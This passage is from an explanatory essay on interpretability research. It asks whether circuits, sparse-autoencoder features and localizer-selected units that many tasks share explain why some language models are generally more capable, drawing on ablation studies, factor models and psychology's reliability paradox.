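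A backbone of this kind resembles the general core that Han's neuron lists lacked, but two tasks can use the same block without sharing any of its thousands of neurons. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* by analysing the same models and tasks at the level of both blocks and neurons. They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and two sets of school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the top 10% of units. They defined the task's circuit as the units kept for at least half of the prompts.

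Changing only the size of the units that made up a circuit changed how much different tasks appeared to share. When the units were whole heads and blocks, the circuits of two different tasks overlapped by 56% on average, and ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. When the units were neurons, that difference was 29.4 points, and almost no two circuits overlapped except those for the two sets of science questions.

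In a typical case, a task's neuron circuit accounted for only 3.9% of the neurons that mattered on a given prompt, while a circuit of heads and blocks accounted for 88.6% of the components that mattered. Neurons that mattered for one sum usually didn't matter for the next. Han and colleagues added up scores over all the prompts in a task, so a neuron could be on their list because it mattered a great deal to a few prompts. The lists describe a task on average, and two tasks might have more or less in common on particular prompts than the lists show.

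Li and Subramani then separated the heads and blocks that two tasks shared from those that belonged to only one of the circuits. Ablating the shared part did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the part exclusive to one task usually harmed other tasks about as much as that task. The parts exclusive to the addition circuit, however, accounted for 95% of the accuracy on addition and only 25% of the accuracy on other tasks.

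In one model, Llama-3.2-3B, 17 units were in the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were blocks of neurons and three were attention heads. One of the heads attended mainly to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to words relevant to each task. Li and Subramani suggest that the blocks do general work, such as storing knowledge and putting words into a form that later layers can use. They also say such reuse might help models generalise, but leave testing this to future work.

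The measured overlap also depends on the attribution method. Li and Subramani identified each circuit of heads and blocks with two methods, one that averages gradients and one that replaces the gradient with a different signal. For the same task in the same model, the two circuits overlapped by only 23%, less than half the overlap between different tasks under the gradient method. If two studies report different amounts of sharing in two models, the difference may therefore come from the methods rather than the models.

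### Features shared by in-context tasks

Neurons may appear specialised to a task but inconsistent within it partly because each neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Features from sparse autoencoders should avoid some of this problem. Li and Subramani repeated their analysis with such features in Gemma-2-2B and found that circuits made of features were about as specific to their tasks as circuits made of neurons, and only slightly more consistent from prompt to prompt.

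Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, searched the same model for features with a more general role and found a small group of them. They studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples or rules in the prompt without any further training. The four tasks were:

- copying the word that followed an earlier occurrence of a random sequence
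- giving the label that the prompt had assigned to certain words
- completing rules about invented categories
- translating words after seeing a few translations

Each task had 50,000 examples, drawn from 1,000 families of prompts with different wording or content. Hoang and colleagues kept the features that were active at the last position in at least 90% of examples and were similarly consistent within at least 90% of the families. Only 4 to 78 of about 65,000 features passed, depending on the task and the type of autoencoder.

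Some features appeared for several tasks. With one type of autoencoder, the copying task had five features and the labelling task had nine. Four features were shared, an overlap of 40% of the ten distinct features.

To test whether the model depends on these features, Hoang and colleagues ablated each task's set together. On examples that the intact model had answered correctly, removing the nine labelling features cut accuracy to 18.4%. Removing nine other features that were active about as often and as strongly left accuracy at 93.6% on average. All 12 combinations of task and autoencoder showed a larger loss than the matching controls, though the loss ranged from 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points. These experiments show that the model depends on each task's set as a whole. They don't isolate the features that the tasks have in common, so the four features shared by copying and labelling might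 account for most of the lost accuracy or very little of it.

The shared group doesn't serve every task either. It included none of the features that Hoang and colleagues identified for recalling which country a city is in. With one type of autoencoder, those city features made up a fifth of the dictionary, so some overlap would be expected by chance. But the researchers had selected the city features differently, by searching for features that let them change the model's answer about one city to the answer for another. A different selection method might have found features common to both kinds of task.

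The shared features seem to help the model find and use information in the prompt. Other studies also suggest this. In Hanna's results, the circuits for three tasks that require keeping track of people or objects in a text overlapped by 27% on average, well above the median of 11%. Two of the three heads common to all of Li and Subramani's tasks also picked out relevant words in the prompt. A component like this could affect performance on many benchmarks, since most questions contain information the model has to find and use. But the model would need other components to recall facts or do arithmetic.

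The amount of sharing that Hoang and colleagues found depended heavily on the type of autoencoder. For the same model and in-context tasks, the highest overlap between any two tasks was 40% with one type, 36% with another and 13% with a third.

### Benchmarks that draw on several abilities

The tasks in these studies are deliberately narrow, and most require only a word or a number as the answer. The benchmarks used to derive the general factor are broader. A single word problem may involve reading a story, recalling how many days are in a week, keeping track of several quantities and doing arithmetic. Two benchmarks could therefore depend on many of the same components even if narrow tasks taken from them did not.

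Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, tried to measure these mixtures. They defined ten abilities, including deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning and recalling facts, and generated 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. They then estimated how much each of a model's parameters, or weights, mattered to each ability. The importance of a weight was its size multiplied by the gradient of the model's error with respect to it, which approximates how the error would change if the weight were zero. For each ability in turn, they set the top 1.024% of the weights in the blocks of neurons to zero and tested the damaged model on ten benchmarks. The impact of an ability on a benchmark is

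impact = (original score − damaged score) / (original score − chance score)

If a model's score on a four-option test fell from 75% to 70%, the impact would be 5/50, or 0.10.

In Llama-3.1-8B, every benchmark depended on more than one ability, and the benchmarks' names did not reliably indicate which ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ablating the weights for recalling facts had the largest impact, at 0.091, compared with 0.060 for quantitative reasoning. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, reasoning about time and reasoning about everyday causes each had an impact of 0.033, compared with 0.019 for deductive reasoning. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, all ten abilities had impacts between 0.092 and 0.132.

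The impacts on MBPP may be nearly equal because writing a program draws on all ten abilities, or because programs are so fragile that zeroing any 1% of important weights introduces errors. The formula can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't subtract the loss from zeroing the same number of arbitrary weights. The results for HumanEval, another programming test, are more informative because they vary more. The impact was 0.33 for understanding relationships between things and 0.05 for deductive reasoning, a gap that general damage can't easily explain. The lists of weights for different abilities may still overlap, so the ten abilities may not correspond to ten separate sets of components.

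Kim and colleagues also compared the profiles of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The average similarity was 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they took values above 0.5 as a sign of broad agreement. But two unrelated profiles would usually score above 0.5 too, because each profile is a list of ten positive numbers, and such lists tend to score high on this scale. The models may therefore differ considerably in how they use these abilities.

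If benchmarks mix abilities in this way, the sampling explanation is more plausible than the overlaps between narrow tasks suggest. Scores in mathematics and programming could correlate across models because both involve recalling facts and understanding relationships. Kim and colleagues didn't measure how many components two benchmarks share, so the size of this effect is unknown.

One of their preliminary tests suggests a more general kind of dependence. When they removed the top 1.024% of all the model's weights, including those in the attention heads, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.3% to about 10%, whether they had selected the weights for quantitative reasoning or for recalling details of a passage. When they selected only from the weights in blocks of neurons, accuracy stayed at about 74%. On a sample problem, the model that had lost weights throughout began to repeat the same calculation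 endlessly. Those weights evidently support coherent text of any kind, and Han's lists of neurons would not include the ones in the attention heads.

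## Components that are active on many tasks

Researchers use attribution patching and ablation to find components that a model needs for a task. A simpler method, which comes from brain imaging, is to find components whose activity rises during the task. Neuroscientists often have only recordings of brain activity, which don't show what would happen if that activity stopped. In a language model, researchers can also remove a component's activity and check how well the activity predicts the effect of removing it.

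### The localizer method

A *localizer* is a pair of contrasting conditions used to find units that respond more to one than the other. To study demanding reasoning, neuroscientists compare brain activity during hard and easy problems. This comparison identifies the human multiple-demand network, a set of mainly frontal and parietal regions that become more active as many kinds of problem get harder.

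AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same method to language models. In their study, a unit is one number in the output of a layer, so a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer has 131,072 units. For demanding reasoning, they followed these steps:

1. Run the model on 100 hard sums, with numbers between 100 and 200, and 100 easy ones, with numbers between 1 and 20.
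2. Average each unit's activity over the text of each sum.
3. Calculate a t-value for each unit, which compares its activity on the hard and easy sums.
4. Select the 1% of units with the highest t-values.
5. Set those units to zero, test the model on a benchmark, and compare the loss with that from zeroing the same number of random units.

The t-value is

t = (mean on hard − mean on easy) / √(s²_hard/n_hard + s²_easy/n_easy)

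where s² is the variance of the unit's activity within a condition and n is the number of sums. Suppose a unit averages 1.2 on hard sums and 1.0 on easy ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both. Its t-value is 0.2/0.071, or about 2.8. A unit that averages 10 in both conditions is far more active, but its t-value is 0.

The localizer therefore measures how consistently a unit's activity differs between two conditions. The first four steps don't use the model's answers, so they would select the same units even if the model got every sum wrong. Only the ablation in the last step tests whether the model needs those units.

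Unlike attribution patching, a localizer doesn't weight the difference in activity by how much the answer depends on it. But its conditions differ in difficulty rather than in their correct answers, so it could find general-purpose components that Han and colleagues' paired prompts would miss.

Hard and easy conditions can also differ in more than difficulty. The hard sums above contain longer numbers, so some of the selected units may respond to length. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) compared multi-step arithmetic with questions about short stories and found 586 units that responded more to the arithmetic. Those units might simply respond to numbers. Han and colleagues point out that the study didn't test whether the model needed the units.

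### Language, reasoning and social inference

AlKhamissi and colleagues identified language units in 18 models by comparing the units' responses to 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words. The selected units also responded more to new sentences than to equations or computer code. They then ablated these units in ten of the models and tested the models' grammar and language understanding on three benchmarks.

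For reasoning, the researchers tested ten models on MATH, a set of mathematics problems with four answer options each. For social inference, they compared ten stories about a person with a false belief and ten about an outdated photograph or map. They then tested the same ten models on ToMi, a set of two-option questions about where a character will look for an object that someone may have moved. The table gives the average loss across the ten models, calculated from the individual results.

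| Localizer | Benchmarks | Loss from ablating the selected 1% | Loss from ablating a random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Three language benchmarks | 28.5 points | 2.4 points |
| Demanding reasoning | MATH | 3.2 points | 1.8 points |
| Social inference | ToMi | 4.9 points | 4.8 points |

Ablating the language units lowered every model's score by between 13.0 and 38.9 points. Ablating just 0.125% of units lowered the average score by 12.3 points, compared with 0.3 for random units. AlKhamissi and colleagues report effect sizes of 0.8 and 0.1 standard deviations, respectively. Mistral-7B without its top 1% of language units mostly repeated the word "fool" when asked to continue "The quick brown fox".

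AlKhamissi and colleagues note that a model with its language units zeroed can't do any task posed in words. The language units are therefore shared in the causal sense, though perhaps only because every task begins with reading the question. Han's group found much less sharing, since ablating a task's top language neurons lowered scores in other domains by only 0.5 points. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two groups ablated. Han's group changed 0.1% of neurons to their values on a similar prompt. AlKhamissi's group zeroed 1% of the units in the layers' outputs, and zeroing a unit there erases everything that earlier layers had added to that position in the running total.

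The evidence for specialised reasoning and social units is much weaker. AlKhamissi and colleagues report reasoning units in three of the ten models and social units in four. Ablating the selected units lowered the three models' MATH scores by 3.8 to 8.2 points, while ablating random units lowered them by at most 1.2. But the researchers grouped the models by how they responded to ablation, and a few of the ten would probably stand out by chance.

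They also expected larger losses on harder problems, and report this pattern in the same three models. But in one of them, Phi-3.5-mini, the loss was larger on the easiest problems (14.0 points) than on the hardest (4.6 points). This is only weak evidence against specialisation, because the intact model scored only 7 points above guessing on the hardest problems, so its score had little room to fall. Two other models were within about 3 points of guessing on MATH as a whole, so ablation could reveal almost nothing about them.

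On ToMi, Qwen2.5-3B distorts the average. Ablating random units lowered its score by 17.1 points, while ablating its social units lowered it by 3.8. Without this model, the average loss is 5.1 points for social units and 3.4 for random units.

### Stricter comparisons

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) repeated the reasoning and social experiments on a larger scale in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They used the same localizers on 11 language models and five vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The models had 3 to 90 billion parameters. In each model, they separately ablated the 1% of units with the highest t-values, the 1% with the lowest, and 15 random sets of the same size.

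The language models answered questions from MATH and false-belief questions from three benchmarks, which contained 231 short stories, 686 longer ones and 642 questions about conversations. The vision-language models answered math and science questions that required looking at an image.

Ablating the top units did not cause a significantly larger loss than the controls on any of the six benchmarks. On MATH, ablating the bottom units did significantly more damage than ablating either the top units or random ones. Ablating the arithmetic localizer's top units also harmed performance on all three social benchmarks more than ablating the social localizer's top units did. Jamaa and colleagues report significance levels for these comparisons but do not tabulate the average losses. Their tests on images used only five vision-language models and could easily have missed a moderate difference.

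Jamaa and colleagues describe the units with the lowest t-values as the least active, which makes the MATH result sound stranger than it is. A unit whose activation averages 5 on hard arithmetic problems and 8 on easy ones has a very low t-value, but it is active on both and may well matter for arithmetic. The result therefore shows that a stronger response to hard problems is a poor guide to which units a model needs for them, but it doesn't show that inactive units are important.

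Another problem with the social localizer is that it uses only 20 stories. If no unit truly distinguished false beliefs from outdated photographs, about 1,300 of the 131,072 units would still have t-values above 2.55 by chance. Selecting the top 1% always produces a set of units, whether or not any are specialised.

Tsvilodub and colleagues addressed both problems. They used GPT-5 to generate 1,400 localizer items based on material from brain-imaging studies, and chose the units with t-values closest to zero as controls. Across 20 models, ablating the selected units reduced accuracy on social reasoning only slightly more than ablating the controls. On the scale of their statistical model, ablating the selected units had an effect of 0.25, which was 0.06 larger than the effect of ablating the controls, so the controls accounted for about three quarters as large an effect. Ablating the selected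 units also made the models worse at keeping track of objects in a text, which suggests that not all of those units are specific to social reasoning.

Unstable measurements of activity don't explain the weak effect. Tsvilodub and colleagues repeatedly selected units using 90% of the stimuli and checked them on the other 10%. With the standard version of the method, the units still distinguished the two conditions in at least eight of ten checks. Evidently, a unit can respond reliably to a kind of task even when the model can do that task almost as well without the unit.

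### Why activity and importance come apart

Measuring activity alone can rank units in the wrong order, because a unit's contribution to the answer also depends on how later layers weight it. Suppose later layers multiply each unit's activity by a weight and add up the results. A unit with an activity of 10 and a weight of 0 contributes nothing, while a unit with an activity of 0.1 and a weight of 50 contributes 5.

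Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, compared the two ways of ranking by looking for neurons specific to Chinese or English. When they ranked neurons by activity multiplied by its gradient, ablating the top Chinese neurons harmed Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but ablating the top English neurons harmed English significantly more than Chinese in only five. They then ranked neurons in nine of the models by the difference in activity between the two languages. For each language, ablating the top neurons in this ranking harmed that language significantly more than the other in seven of the nine models. The apparent difference between Chinese and English therefore depended on the ranking method.

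A network can rely on a much smaller signal for one task than for another and still perform both equally well. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to detect two properties of its input, one simple and one complex. The network detected both without error on new examples. In its last layer before the output, the simple property accounted for over 50% of the variance in activity and the complex one for about 5%. Even the units that carried information about the complex property usually responded more to the simple one. If reasoning is like the complex property, the most responsive units may mostly reflect simpler aspects of a problem, such as its subject or format.

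Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is, because other components can compensate for its removal. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) studied this in six models trained on the same text in the same order. It used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Certain attention heads find the right name and raise its score. For each model, the study estimated the effect of removing enough of these heads to cut the score lead of "Mary" over "John" by 0.5 if the rest of the model didn't change. Other components made up for the whole loss in the model with 410 million parameters, but about 0.38 of the 0.5 loss remained in the model with 12 billion. Equal losses in a small and a large model therefore don't mean that the two depend equally on the ablated components.

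Some of this compensation occurs without any repair, because ablating a component also removes the opposition it triggers in later components. Suppose one component adds 4 to the score of the right answer, and a later component always subtracts a quarter of whatever the first one adds. Together they add 3. Ablating the first component removes both effects, so the score falls by 3 rather than 4. In Gupta's smallest model, heads that work against the predicted name subtracted about 1.1 from its lead, compared with 0.2 in the largest, so ablation could remove more opposition in the smallest model.

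Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested this explanation in four models that judged whether statements were true, changing a signal gradually instead of deleting it. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the judgment. Of the 81 later components they examined, 68 made contributions that changed roughly in a straight line with the signal, 52 opposing it and 16 reinforcing it. If these components switched on only after damage, their contributions should have stayed flat until the signal became weak and then jumped. The researchers chose components linked to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may differ elsewhere in a model.

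Removing responsive neurons can even improve a model. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), researchers disabled neurons that respond to whoever performs an action in a sentence, then trained the models further to identify who did what. The two smaller models did 2.9% and 1.9% worse than with those neurons intact, while the two larger ones did 1.9% and 14.4% better. The extra training may have helped the models compensate for the loss, so the experiment doesn't show how much they originally relied on those neurons.

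A component's activity still gives some indication of its importance. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined neurons that respond differently to two meanings of a word such as "match". In models with up to 345 million parameters, ablating these neurons changed the predictions three to five times as much as ablating comparable groups of neurons. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, it changed them only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much. Together with the results for language units, this suggests that a localizer works best when the contrast is sharp and the function is basic.

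### Counting widely active units

Counting the units that are active on many tasks requires several localizers, each based on a different kind of task. Tsvilodub and colleagues used a suitable rule in a stricter version of their method, scoring each unit by its lowest t-value across several pairs of conditions so that it qualified only if it responded in every pair. AlKhamissi's and Jamaa's groups each used a single arithmetic contrast to identify reasoning units, so they didn't establish that these units become more active on hard problems of other kinds, as the multiple-demand network does in people.

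Counting units this way would help identify candidates for ablation and compare models with brain scans, which also record activity. It could also test the weak claim, since a measure can predict capability without causing it. For that test, the number of units must be able to vary between models. Both groups selected fixed percentages of units, so two models of the same size would get the same count even if their abilities differed greatly. A better count would use the same t-value cut-off and the same prompts for every model.

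Such a count could not establish the strong claim. A component may be active on two tasks without affecting the answer to either, and one that affects both answers may play a different role in each. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) notes that when two tasks use the same attention head, the head may respond to different facts in each and affect later components differently.

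Neither AlKhamissi's group nor Jamaa's examined how the units it identified relate to differences in general performance between models. The results for individual models from AlKhamissi's group show little sign of a simple relation. Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3.1-8B had almost the same average on the language benchmarks, 77.7% and 77.1%, but ablating their language units lowered Phi's score by 36.8 points and Llama's by 21.2. Jamaa's group tested models in a wide range of sizes but analysed them together.

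Tsvilodub and colleagues found no clear difference in how much performance small, medium and large models lost when they ablated the social units. In a separate test of 48 models, accuracy on social reasoning correlated 0.68 with accuracy on implied meanings. They didn't examine whether the models that did better on both tasks also had more units shared between the two tasks.

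## Why a shared component need not explain differences between models

Every task a model does may depend on the same component, yet that component may have nothing to do with why another model scores higher. Psychology has faced the same problem. In 1957 Lee Cronbach complained that the field had split into two disciplines, one studying how minds work in general and the other studying how people differ. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) argues that researchers can largely answer either question without the other. A perfect account of how people do arithmetic might not explain why some do it better. Someone could also know that practice explains the differences between chess players and still know almost nothing about how a player chooses a move. The paper attributes many mistakes in psychology to treating an answer to one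 question as an answer to the other, as when researchers infer from a general factor in test scores that the brain has a general intelligence module.

Biologists face the same problem with genes. In *Causes that Make a Difference* (Waters, 2007), the philosopher Kenneth Waters points out that much of a cell's machinery is as necessary for a trait as the genes are. *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?* (Northcott, 2009) recounts his example of experiments on eye colour in fruit flies. Many things could have changed the flies' eye colour, but only one gene actually varied among the flies in the laboratory, so that gene explained all the differences in their eye colour.

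### Scores as sums of components

A simple model makes the point exact:

score of model i on task t = Σₖ (dₜₖ × cᵢₖ) + remainder

The sum runs over all components k. The dependence dₜₖ is how much task t relies on component k, and the strength cᵢₖ is how well that component works in model i. The equation has the same form as the factor model, but researchers infer factors from scores, whereas they could in principle find components inside an AI model.

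Ablating component k sets its strength to zero, so model i loses dₜₖ × cᵢₖ points on task t. The loss depends on the component's strength in that model, cᵢₖ. Differences between models depend on how much this strength varies across models, which a single ablation can't show.

If the strengths vary independently of one another, and the remainders are unrelated, then for two tasks t and u

covariance = Σₖ dₜₖ × dᵤₖ × variance(cₖ)

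The correlation between two sets of scores is their covariance divided by both standard deviations. Each component contributes to the covariance in proportion to the variance of its strength across models. It contributes nothing if one of the tasks doesn't need it or if it is equally strong in every model.

If the strengths of different components rise and fall together, the formula gains a term for each pair of components. That term is task t's dependence on one component, multiplied by task u's dependence on the other and by the covariance of the two strengths. Two tasks can therefore correlate even when they share no component.

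### A component that every task needs

Suppose that component A finds the relevant information in a question, and that mathematics and history both need it. Each subject also needs a component of its own:

mathematics = 60A + 20B

history = 60A + 20C

Four models all have A at strength 1, with every combination of B and C at 0 or 1.

| Model | A | B | C | Mathematics | History | Mathematics without A | History without A |
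|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating A lowers every model's score by 60 points in each subject, while ablating B or C lowers it by at most 20 in either. Yet A explains none of the differences between the four models, which come entirely from B and C. Scores in the two subjects are also uncorrelated across the models, so there is no general factor for A to explain.

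Now suppose that A still averages 1 but varies across a larger set of models. B and C each give their own subject a standard deviation of 10 points, as in the table. If A has a standard deviation of 0.1, it adds a standard deviation of 6 points to both subjects, and the correlation between them is 36/(36 + 100), or 0.26. If A has a standard deviation of 0.2, it adds 12 points, and the correlation is 144/(144 + 100), or 0.59. Ablating A lowers scores by an average of 60 points in every case, so an ablation study of a typical model would give the same result whether A explained most of the variation in scores or none.

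The "MLP backbone" that Hanna and colleagues found may be a component of this kind. All five of their models had one, so its presence can't explain why one model is better than another. Differences in its quality might, but Hanna and colleagues didn't measure them.

### A general factor with no shared component

Suppose instead that ten tasks each need a component that no other task uses. All ten components improve with the amount of computation used in training, and each tenfold increase adds 10 points to every score. The sample has equal numbers of models trained with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of computation. Each component also varies independently, with a standard deviation of 5 points.

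Differences in compute give each task's scores a variance of 125, and variation in the task's own component adds 25. The correlation between any two tasks is 125/150, or 0.83, about the same as the average in Krakauer's benchmark table. A factor analysis would find one general factor accounting for 83% of the variance. But ablating any one of the ten components would harm only one task. Among models trained with equal compute, the correlations would vanish.

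The strength of a general factor adds little to what the correlations already show. *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), an essay on human intelligence testing, points out that positive correlations mathematically guarantee a general factor. In the essay's thousand simulations of random positive correlations among five imaginary tests, a single factor described 47% of the variance on average. The general factor in benchmark scores usually accounts for more than that because the correlations between benchmarks are unusually high.

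The same essay applies the method to ten attributes of car models, including price, weight, horsepower and turning radius. The leading factor is roughly the car's size, and every attribute rises with it except fuel economy, which falls. Size is a real and useful property, but it isn't a separate part that a mechanic could remove. Human fitness shows a similar pattern. In *Factors of mental and physical abilities*, the blogger dynomight (2021) looked at three studies that gave students batteries of physical tests, such as hand grip and pull-ups. Most of the tests in each battery correlated positively and none correlated negatively, though nobody thinks that a single organ produces fitness.

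Correlations can also arise without any outside cause like compute, through the mutual reinforcement of abilities that van der Maas's group proposed. In the group's equation, each ability xᵢ grows towards a limit Kᵢ of its own and other abilities speed it up. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ xⱼ

where Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. Take two abilities that help each other with a strength of 0.3, and let their limits vary independently and equally between individuals. Solving the two equations makes each final ability proportional to its own limit plus 0.3 times the other's limit. Their correlation is then 2 × 0.3/(1 + 0.3²), or 0.55. In the general case, as van der Maas and colleagues note, equal amounts of help between all abilities imply exactly the same covariances as a one-factor model with equal loadings.

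In this equation M is the same for everyone. A mechanism that doesn't vary can therefore determine which differences go together, even though the differences themselves come from the limits. In language models, the shared architecture and training objective that Krakauer describes could be such a mechanism.

Neither an ablation nor a general factor can therefore support the strong claim without data on how much the components vary.

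### When a shared component does explain differences

The two examples don't refute the strong claim, because shared components may well vary between models. If they do, they are good candidates for explaining general differences in capability. If a component serves ten tasks and works better in one model than in another, that model will score higher on all ten. Ten separate components would give the same general advantage only if all of them were better, which is unlikely by chance, though more compute or better data could easily improve them all.

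A model might also gain by using the same component for more of its tasks. The equation can allow for this by letting the dependence d, as well as the strength c, differ between models. For example, two models could have equally good components for finding information in a question, but only one might use its component when writing code. This version of the strong claim, in which sharing itself varies, needs separate evidence because measuring how well a component works wouldn't detect this difference.

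Adding up components probably understates the importance of a shared step, because a failure at one step can spoil the whole answer. Process overlap theory, the modern relative of Thomson's sampling explanation, makes such failures central to human intelligence. In the version set out by Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, a test question may draw on several domains, such as spatial processing and executive attention (the control of what one attends to). Strength in one spatial process can make up for weakness in another, but strength in spatial processing can't make up for weak attention. The chance of a right answer is the product

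P(correct) = P(domain 1) × P(domain 2) × …

If a model finds the relevant information in 60% of questions, and then does the arithmetic correctly 95% of the time or recalls the right fact 90% of the time, it will score 57% on arithmetic and 54% on facts. The weak shared step limits both scores. Perfect arithmetic would raise the first only to 60%, whereas finding the relevant information 90% of the time would raise the two scores to about 86% and 81%.

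A bottleneck can explain the difference between poor and middling models but little of the difference between strong ones. If three strong models find the information 99%, 99.5% and 99.9% of the time, the shared step can make a difference of less than one percentage point between them, and something else must explain any larger gap. The theory also doesn't identify the bottleneck. Conway and colleagues hold that no single process is necessary for every question, and they acknowledge that the nature of the attention processes involved is still unclear, even in people.

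To support the strong claim, researchers would first have to identify the same component in several models. This is hard because neuron 500 in one model has no special relation to neuron 500 in another, so they would have to match components by what they do. Then they would need a measure of the component's strength that doesn't include the benchmark score. For an attention head that finds names in a text, this measure could be how often the head attends to the right name.

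A difference in ablation loss between two models does not necessarily reflect a difference in strength. In the equation, the loss is dependence times strength, so comparing losses would reveal differences in strength if dependence were the same in every model. But Gupta and colleagues found that real models compensate for damage to different degrees, and a model close to guessing has little accuracy to lose.

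If researchers can measure a component's strength, they can distinguish the gains predicted by the strong claim from those expected from scale. Suppose that arithmetic depends on component A with a weight of 60, translation with a weight of 20 and spelling not at all. A model whose A is stronger by 0.1 should score 6 points higher on arithmetic, 2 points higher on translation and no higher on spelling than a model of the same size and training data. More compute, by contrast, would probably improve spelling too. Even if the gains matched the prediction, they could come from an unmeasured component that the tasks depend on in the same pattern, so researchers would still need an experiment that changed A.

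### Pigeons and the choice of models

An older argument about AI makes a similar distinction using birds. LessWrong's *General intelligence* says that anyone trying to build the first aeroplane should ask how birds stay in the air at all, rather than start by looking for a "Fly-Q", a factor that predicts which pigeons fly faster or turn more tightly. The entry is probably by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI. The editors of LessWrong, a discussion forum, list it in a selection of his work, but other people also wrote for Arbital, the site where it first appeared.

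All healthy pigeons have wings, which make flight possible, but one pigeon may be slower than another because of its age or an old injury. Katja Grace, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), applies similar reasoning to people. Human brains are nearly identical compared with other animals' brains or other brains that could exist. The theory, which the blog calls "mutational load", is that people differ partly in how many slightly harmful mutations they carry. If that is right, we can learn little from differences in human ability about the design that makes human thought possible.

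The entry argues for shared components only to explain the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Humans are better than other primates at building ships, forging metal and fighting with spears, and the entry argues that there would be no reason for this if these tasks had no mental work in common. But a larger brain might improve many separate processes at once, as in the example of the ten separate components. This objection is fairly weak for humans, because evolution had no opportunity to build a separate process for shipbuilding, so people must have reused abilities that evolved for something else. The entry's argument carries over poorly to language models, however, because they train directly on text about ships, metalwork and almost everything else, and so could develop separate components for each.

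Comparing GPT-2 with a current model is more like comparing a bird with an animal that can't fly, while comparing two leading models is like comparing two pigeons. People all have brains of similar size and design, but the models in a single study may differ more than tenfold in parameter count, and some may have had kinds of training that others lacked. A property that distinguishes the models at opposite ends of such a range doesn't necessarily distinguish models that are close together within it.

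Northcott points out that the gene was the only cause of differences in the fruit flies' eye colour because of the particular flies the experimenters had. If some flies had lacked a protein necessary for the colour, the protein would also have been a cause of the differences. Similarly, adding GPT-2 to a sample of capable models makes anything GPT-2 lacks a possible explanation of differences in capability.

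Mixing very different models can also produce a high correlation that doesn't hold within either kind. In a hypothetical example, a group of strong models averages 2 units higher on both sharing and capability than an equally large group of weak models. Within each group, the two measures vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.3. Sharing and capability then correlate 0.92 across all the models but not at all within either group, so sharing wouldn't help predict which of two strong models was better. A claim that sharing explains capability should therefore state the range of models it covers, and researchers should check the relation within narrower groups.

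### Robust effects and unreliable rankings

A measure of sharing must also rank models consistently, and many well-established effects rank individuals inconsistently. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in, and they are slower when the word "red" appears in blue ink. Experimenters can show this effect with quite small samples. Yet Krajcsi (2026) explains in *Reliability and statistical power* that when the same people are tested twice, those who show the largest effect the first time often don't the second time. Psychologists call this the reliability paradox.

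The explanation lies in the definition:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

True variance is how much individuals really differ, and error variance is the noise in measuring them. An effect is easiest to demonstrate when everyone shows it to about the same degree, but then the true variance is small, so even modest noise scrambles the ranking of individuals. In an example from Krajcsi, an instrument with an error variance of 30 has a reliability of 0.87 when the true variance is 200, but only 0.14 when the true variance is 5.

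Han's group found that tasks from the same domain overlapped by about 10 percentage points more than tasks from different domains. Suppose that the true size of this gap varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and that the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 point. The average gap would then be about nine times the standard deviation of the measured values, so it would clearly be real. But the reliability would be only 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 0.2, and a ranking of models by this gap would be mostly noise. Han and colleagues did find that the order of *pairs of tasks* was much the same across models, but that order could be identical in every model even if the models were impossible to rank.

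The formula for how much low reliability weakens a correlation, which Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, use for psychological tests, is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Suppose the true correlation between sharing and capability is 0.5. If the measure of sharing has a reliability of 0.4 and the measure of capability has a reliability of 0.9, the expected observed correlation is 0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.9), or 0.3. Long benchmarks measure capability reliably, so most of the drop would come from the measure of sharing. Researchers who find a weak correlation therefore need to estimate that measure's reliability before they can tell whether sharing matters little or they measured it badly.

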